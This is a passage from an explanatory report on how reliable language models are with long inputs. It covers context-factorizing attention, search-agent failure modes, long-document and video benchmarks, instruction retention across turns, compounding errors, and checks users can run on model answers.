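after the opening instructions, where σ is the length of the longest block. Moving one step right or one step down adds σ, so to the model, every row and column looks like a continuous short text. A novel of 750,000 tokens, split into 1,500 blocks of 500, forms a grid of 39 by 39 and needs only about 39,000 positions.

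Eltahir and colleagues compared the method with reading the whole input at once, or as much of it as fits:

| Model | Test | Ordinary reading | Factorized Context Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | LongVideoBench | 46.4% | 56.3% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Video-MME, long videos | 44.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | LongVideoBench | 62.7% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Video-MME, long videos | 58.7% | 56.2% |
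| Qwen3-4B | Questions about novels | 65.5% | 79.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Questions about novels | 67.7% | 79.0% |

Some of the novels were longer than the models' windows, so ordinary reading missed their endings. On the novels that fit, Qwen3-4B still improved from 70.3 to 81.1 percent, which suggests that short reads reduced distraction. Llama improved only from 74.7 to 77.2 percent, which could be chance. The method was most useful for finding single sentences beyond the window. In texts up to four times as long as its window, Llama found 98.5 percent of them, compared with 36.4 percent when it read only the part that fit. Within the window, ordinary reading was slightly better.

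With Qwen3-4B, the first answer about a novel took 15 seconds to begin instead of 42. Later answers took 2.9 seconds, compared with 0.4 for ordinary reading with stored keys and values. The method needs access to the model's attention layers, so outsiders can't use it with Claude or GPT models. The experiments cover only open models with two to eight billion parameters. The method also shares the main weakness of searching, which is that it reads far too little of the text to answer a question that depends on every chapter. The final read of the 750,000-token novel would include 39 of its 1,500 blocks.

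## How far can a model be trusted with a long document, video or working session?

How far a model can be trusted depends mostly on the task. Judging by GPT-6 Astra's MRCR scores, the best models of late 2026 are very good at finding one passage in a long text. They are much less dependable when an answer has to include every relevant detail, or when the work lasts a whole day. Trust also depends on how a model fails, because users can notice some failures and not others.

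### What failure looks like to the user

Suppose a user gives a model a folder of lease documents and asks which clauses let the landlord end the lease early. The answer can go wrong in four ways:

- The model confidently cites a clause from an outdated draft.
- It lists three of the four clauses and omits the last.
- It reports that there is no such clause, although there is one.
- It gives up and says that it couldn't determine the answer.

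If a model gives up, the user can see that and try again. But a wrong or incomplete list looks just like a good one, and a false "not found" is easy to believe if the user didn't expect to find anything.

Most tests simply count all of these as wrong answers. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, recorded how each attempt ended. They tested four open models as search agents, which answer a hard question by searching and reading documents for up to 100 turns. Another model classified the outcomes, and it agreed with human experts on 98.7 percent of a sample of 300 attempts.

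The table shows the outcomes for two of the models as percentages of all attempts. The figures for confident wrong answers are 100 minus the sum of the other three columns.

| Model | Test | Right answer | Gave up, or gave a wrong answer with doubts | Confident wrong answer | Reached a limit without answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | BrowseComp | 33.8% | 58.2% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | BrowseComp-Plus | 65.6% | 26.0% | 0.8% | 7.6% |
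| GLM-4.7 | xbench-DeepSearch | 56.0% | 17.0% | 27.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | BrowseComp | 35.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | BrowseComp-Plus | 72.0% | 23.6% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | xbench-DeepSearch | 56.2% | 20.4% | 23.4% | 0.0% |

About a quarter of attempts on xbench-DeepSearch ended in a confident wrong answer, compared with about 1 percent on BrowseComp-Plus. A confident tone is therefore a much better sign of a correct answer on some tasks than on others.

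This classification counts an agent that reports finding no match as having given up. False denials are clearer in yes-or-no tests. For example, GPT-5.5 denied 15.7 percent of the true facts about videos with inserted advertisements, and there were also mistaken "no" answers in GraphNIAH.

Omissions are harder to count, because someone has to know what a complete answer would contain. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, tested agents on tax work in *DAYJOB* (2026). In one case, a homeowner who had moved out of her condo in August 2024 wanted to know whether selling in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. The agent correctly answered that either date would satisfy the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't mention that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale were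 delayed. Checking the agent's conclusion against the tax rules wouldn't have revealed the omission.

### Search agents that stop too early

Accuracy dropped sharply in longer attempts for all four models that Xia and colleagues tested. When the agents made mistakes in short attempts, they were more often confident in their answers. In long attempts, they mostly gave up or gave a wrong answer they were unsure of, well before filling their context windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens.

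Harder questions take longer to research, so long attempts would have lower accuracy even if a long history did no harm. To account for this, the researchers ran each question five times. Even on questions that a model answered correctly at least four times out of five, it often failed by giving up or doubting, which suggests that the agents abandoned searches they could have finished. Fruitless steps seem to contribute too. Among GLM-4.7's attempts of similar length, those with more fruitless steps generally ended in giving up or doubting more often.

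Prompting the GLM-4.7 agent up to two times to keep searching barely reduced its rate of early endings on BrowseComp, from 58.2 to 57.8 percent.

Shortening the history worked better. The researchers compared seven methods, which summarise the history, delete old search results or give subtasks to other agents that return only a summary. Giving subtasks to other agents worked best for Qwen3.5, raising its average accuracy on the three tests from 54.4 to 64.9 percent. It was the least effective of the seven for GLM-4.7, which did best when the history was summarised each time it reached a set length. That raised its accuracy from 51.8 to 60.4 percent.

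Qwen3.5 made an average of 57 tool calls per BrowseComp question with subtasks, compared with 22 without, so part of these gains may come from the extra searching. In 30 percent of attempts with subtasks, it reached the turn limit without an answer. A stricter limit on the history mostly changed how the agent failed. When the software summarised Qwen3.5's history at 32,000 tokens instead of 64,000, early endings fell from 20.2 to 2.4 percent, but attempts without any answer rose from 16.0 to 38.0 percent, and accuracy rose only from 45.0 to 46.6 percent.

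The other remedy filters the agent's attempts and leaves its history unchanged. The researchers ran each agent eight times per question, discarded the attempts in which it gave up or expressed doubt, and chose an answer from the rest. Discarding those attempts raised average accuracy by 2.6 to 4.9 points. With Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp, the most common answer was right for 52.7 percent of questions without the filter and 62.3 percent with it. The filter needs access to the agent's reasoning, which companies usually hide, so the study includes no commercial models.

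### Manuals, videos and discussion threads

With realistic material, a model must also find the relevant part. In *MMCL-Bench*, Yifan Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave models manuals, diagrams, videos or labelled pictures that taught a rule or procedure, then asked them to apply it to a new image. A model completes each of the 102 tasks only if its answer meets every criterion listed for that task.

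GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning did best, meeting 76.6 percent of the criteria but completing only 26.5 percent of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 met 66.0 percent and completed 19.6 percent. The typical failure was therefore a mostly correct answer with something wrong or missing, such as one coordinate or one step.

Assembly manuals were the hardest material, with an average completion rate of 4.2 percent. The model has to match a half-built object to the right page and step, even though the drawings may show it from another angle. Looking in the wrong place was involved in 32 percent of GPT-5.4's failed answers on tasks with manuals and other procedures, but in none of its failures on the other two types of task.

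On a small set of assembly tasks, GPT-5.4 met 59.0 percent of the criteria without help and 70.5 percent when Chen and colleagues told it which page to use, but it still didn't complete any of the tasks. With a cropped view of the relevant part, it completed 12.5 percent of the tasks but met only 63.8 percent of the criteria, probably because the crop sometimes removed useful context.

Misreading pictures caused at least as much trouble. In a separate experiment with 24 mostly artificial tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 37.5 percent when given only the original material, 62.5 percent when the researchers added a written description of the test image, and 75.0 percent when they also put the teaching material into words. MMCL-Bench has no human scores, so it's hard to say how many tasks a careful person would complete.

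*LongSocialBench* (Xinyi Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) tests models on long text with 1,462 multiple-choice questions about 94 complete online discussions, whose median length is about 73,000 tokens. One question asks where the longest chain of replies shifts from class and privilege to how companies distribute wages. Words like "class" and "wages" appear throughout the discussion, so searching for them doesn't locate the shift.

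Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 18 models, at 63.0 percent, while five human readers averaged 72.4 percent. The models averaged 43.9 percent, not much better than the 38.0 percent they averaged without the discussion. They averaged 55.0 percent when given only the relevant part of it.

The strongest model, Opus 4.7, had more trouble judging how comments counted under a question's definition than finding the right ones. In a test with 510 of the questions, it scored 63.1 percent when it reasoned step by step. Telling it which part to read raised its score to 66.7 percent, while telling it instead how each comment counted raised it to 81.4 percent. With both, it scored 98.6 percent. Discussion length had only a weak negative rank correlation with accuracy (−0.18), though no discussion was longer than 119,000 tokens.

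### Do early instructions survive a long session?

Users often set a rule at the start of a session, such as answering in exactly three bullet points. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested whether seven models still followed such rules 3 to 12 turns later, after related requests that made the rule inconvenient. A response counted as a success only if it followed the rule and did what the user had just asked.

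DeepSeek-v4-Flash succeeded every time, GPT-5.4 94.4 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 90.4 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 62.4 percent. On average, though, the models did about as well after 12 turns (90.0 percent) as after three (90.9 percent). In a follow-up without Gemini, the success rate was 94.4 percent after 12 turns and 90.3 percent after 50, a difference of three responses out of the 72 at each length.

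In 70 of the 79 failures, the model could still state the rule when the researchers asked in a separate copy of the conversation, so a user learns little by asking a model whether it remembers its instructions. In the 50-turn conversations, all five failures on numerical rules involved counting something within the response. The study is small, and its figures for the separate kinds of rule contradict each other, so only the overall figures are usable.

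Repeating the rule recovered 62 percent of the lost compliance and used 13 percent more tokens. This works only if the reminder is up to date. In a test where the user had changed the rule, outdated reminders made models follow the old version in 74.3 percent of cases.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) also suggests that models have more trouble applying information than storing it. The small model Qwen3-8B had to track a state that changed seven times over 16 turns. It committed violations in 28.5 percent of the relevant attempts when it acted at once, but in only 4.6 percent when it reasoned first.

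A model's own earlier answers can distract it. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which performance fell by an average of 39 percent when the user revealed a task bit by bit instead of all at once. The models tended to answer too early and then rely on their earlier mistakes.

Some products replace old conversations with notes, but these omit information too. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) tested two such systems, Mem0 and MemU. As sessions got longer, the notes left out more of the facts that later questions needed, especially facts from the middle of a session or among unrelated topics. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a second agent tracked the work and put facts back into the input when they were likely to affect the next decision, which raised success on two agent tests.

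The newest models still fall short over a full day of work. In ORGWorld, a test with simulated nine-hour workdays, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20 percent, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests on tasks done by staff at the research group Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research. The leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a follow-up by Hong (2026), describes a later round in which none of six models, including these two, met the standard Epoch sets for employees. These tests measure judgement, skill and endurance together, so we can't tell from the scores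 how much of the shortfall is due to distraction.

### Why a high average is a weak guarantee

Suppose a user asks a model to look up 50 figures in an annual report, and the model gets each one right 98 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

On average, one of the 50 figures is wrong, but the user doesn't know which. For a 95 percent chance that all 50 are right, each lookup would have to succeed about 99.9 percent of the time.

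Errors often aren't independent, which makes average accuracy an even worse guide to how many reports will be flawless. Suppose each report requires 50 lookups and the model gets 98 percent of all lookups right. If its errors are all in the 2 percent of reports that are bad scans, where every lookup fails, then 98 percent of reports are flawless. If it makes exactly one mistake in every report, none are.

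In a working session, one error tends to cause others. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, describes agents that lose track of the original goal or repeat failed steps. It also notes that most agents have little ability to detect and undo an early mistake.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, on artificial tasks of different lengths. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by looking up each link. Seven of the models always succeeded with two links, but with 16, none succeeded more than a third of the time. Of the three formulas Mittal tried across the study, the one that usually fitted best treats steps as independent, so the success rate is the accuracy per step raised to the power of the number of steps. But accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third of a long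 run to 44 percent in the last third, so a forecast based on the early steps would be too optimistic.

Mittal also found that shortening the history made success fall faster as the number of steps grew. An agent that keeps account balances needs the result of every earlier step. A search agent can do without most of its failed searches, which may explain why the results for search agents seem to conflict with Mittal's.

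An average can also hide a weakness on one type of question, as Claude Opus 4.7's did on BABILong.

### Which checks help

A user can ask the model to quote the passage behind each claim, then search the document for the quotation. This quickly exposes invented evidence, but it can't reveal omissions, and it doesn't help much if the model quotes the right passage but misjudges it. In a sample of 50 LongSocialBench questions that Opus 4.7 got wrong despite having the relevant part of the discussion, 60 percent of the errors came from misapplying the question's definition.

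Running a task several times reduces errors to the extent that the errors are independent. If a model is wrong 10 percent of the time, the majority answer from three independent runs is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. But repetition doesn't help when a misleading clause fools the model in every run. The search agents improved considerably with repeated runs, so at least some of their errors varied from run to run.

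Shuffling the documents between runs can reveal answers that depend on position. This makes sense for a folder of separate reports but not for a text whose order carries meaning. For example, shuffling the comments in LongSocialBench lowered the models' average score from 43.9 to 40.4 percent.

To estimate how much a model misses, a user can plant facts in a copy of the document and count how many the model finds. The user has to plant a fairly large number, because a model that misses 14 percent of such facts still has about a 5 percent chance of finding all of 20. The planted facts also have to resemble the real ones in wording and topic. A sentence about sandwiches in a contract is too easy to find, while a clause that contradicts the rest of the contract could itself mislead the model.

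If the user knows which part of a manual or long video matters, the simplest way to help the model is to point it there. Letting a model go back over the material is less certain to work. On MMCL-Bench, GPT-5.4 went from completing 26.5 percent of the tasks to 31.4 percent when it worked as an agent, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 19.6 to 18.6 percent.

### Does distraction show that models don't reason?

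Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that a model that understood the kiwi problem in GSM-NoOp would ignore the remark about small kiwis, and that a model that subtracts the small kiwis is imitating solutions from its training data. Common replies are that people get distracted too, that the prompt implies everything in it matters, and that newer models make the mistake less often.

People also make mistakes with long material. Their accuracy in VideoOdyssey fell when a question required watching a longer stretch of video, and readers missed more than a quarter of the questions in LongSocialBench. But the results depend on which people are tested. Trained contributors who checked one another's draft questions for LongSocialBench chose the intended answer 91.4 percent of the time. On DistractionBench, people mixed up unrelated parts of a video less often than even GPT-5.5. None of these human scores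 comes from asking the same question with and without the extra material, so they don't measure how much it distracts people. They also don't show how often people would subtract the small kiwis, and even if many did, that wouldn't show that the models had reasoned.

The point about prompts is reasonable for school problems, where pupils expect every number to have a use, and it fits the finding that merely announcing a caption changed some of LLaVA-1.5's answers about pictures. But it can't explain why adding "Computers are useful." makes "Berlin" less likely in models that haven't been trained to follow instructions. If cooperation were the only cause, telling the models what to use should solve the problem, yet naming the right image helped Qwen2.5-VL only a little. Qwen3-32B also checked its work less when given a passage of Shakespeare, even though it called the passage irrelevant.

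There is good evidence that newer models are less easily distracted in retrieval, where unrelated filler and the position of the relevant information now make little difference to the best models. The evidence is weaker for reasoning, because recent models have no public scores on GSM-NoOp, and unrelated text before olympiad problems lowered the accuracy of several 2026 models.

A wrong answer alone is also not enough to support Mirzadeh and colleagues' conclusion. Irrelevant captions mostly change answers that a model only narrowly preferred. This pattern suggests interference with a process that often works. It is hard to reconcile with either a model that never reasons or one whose reasoning considers only what is relevant.
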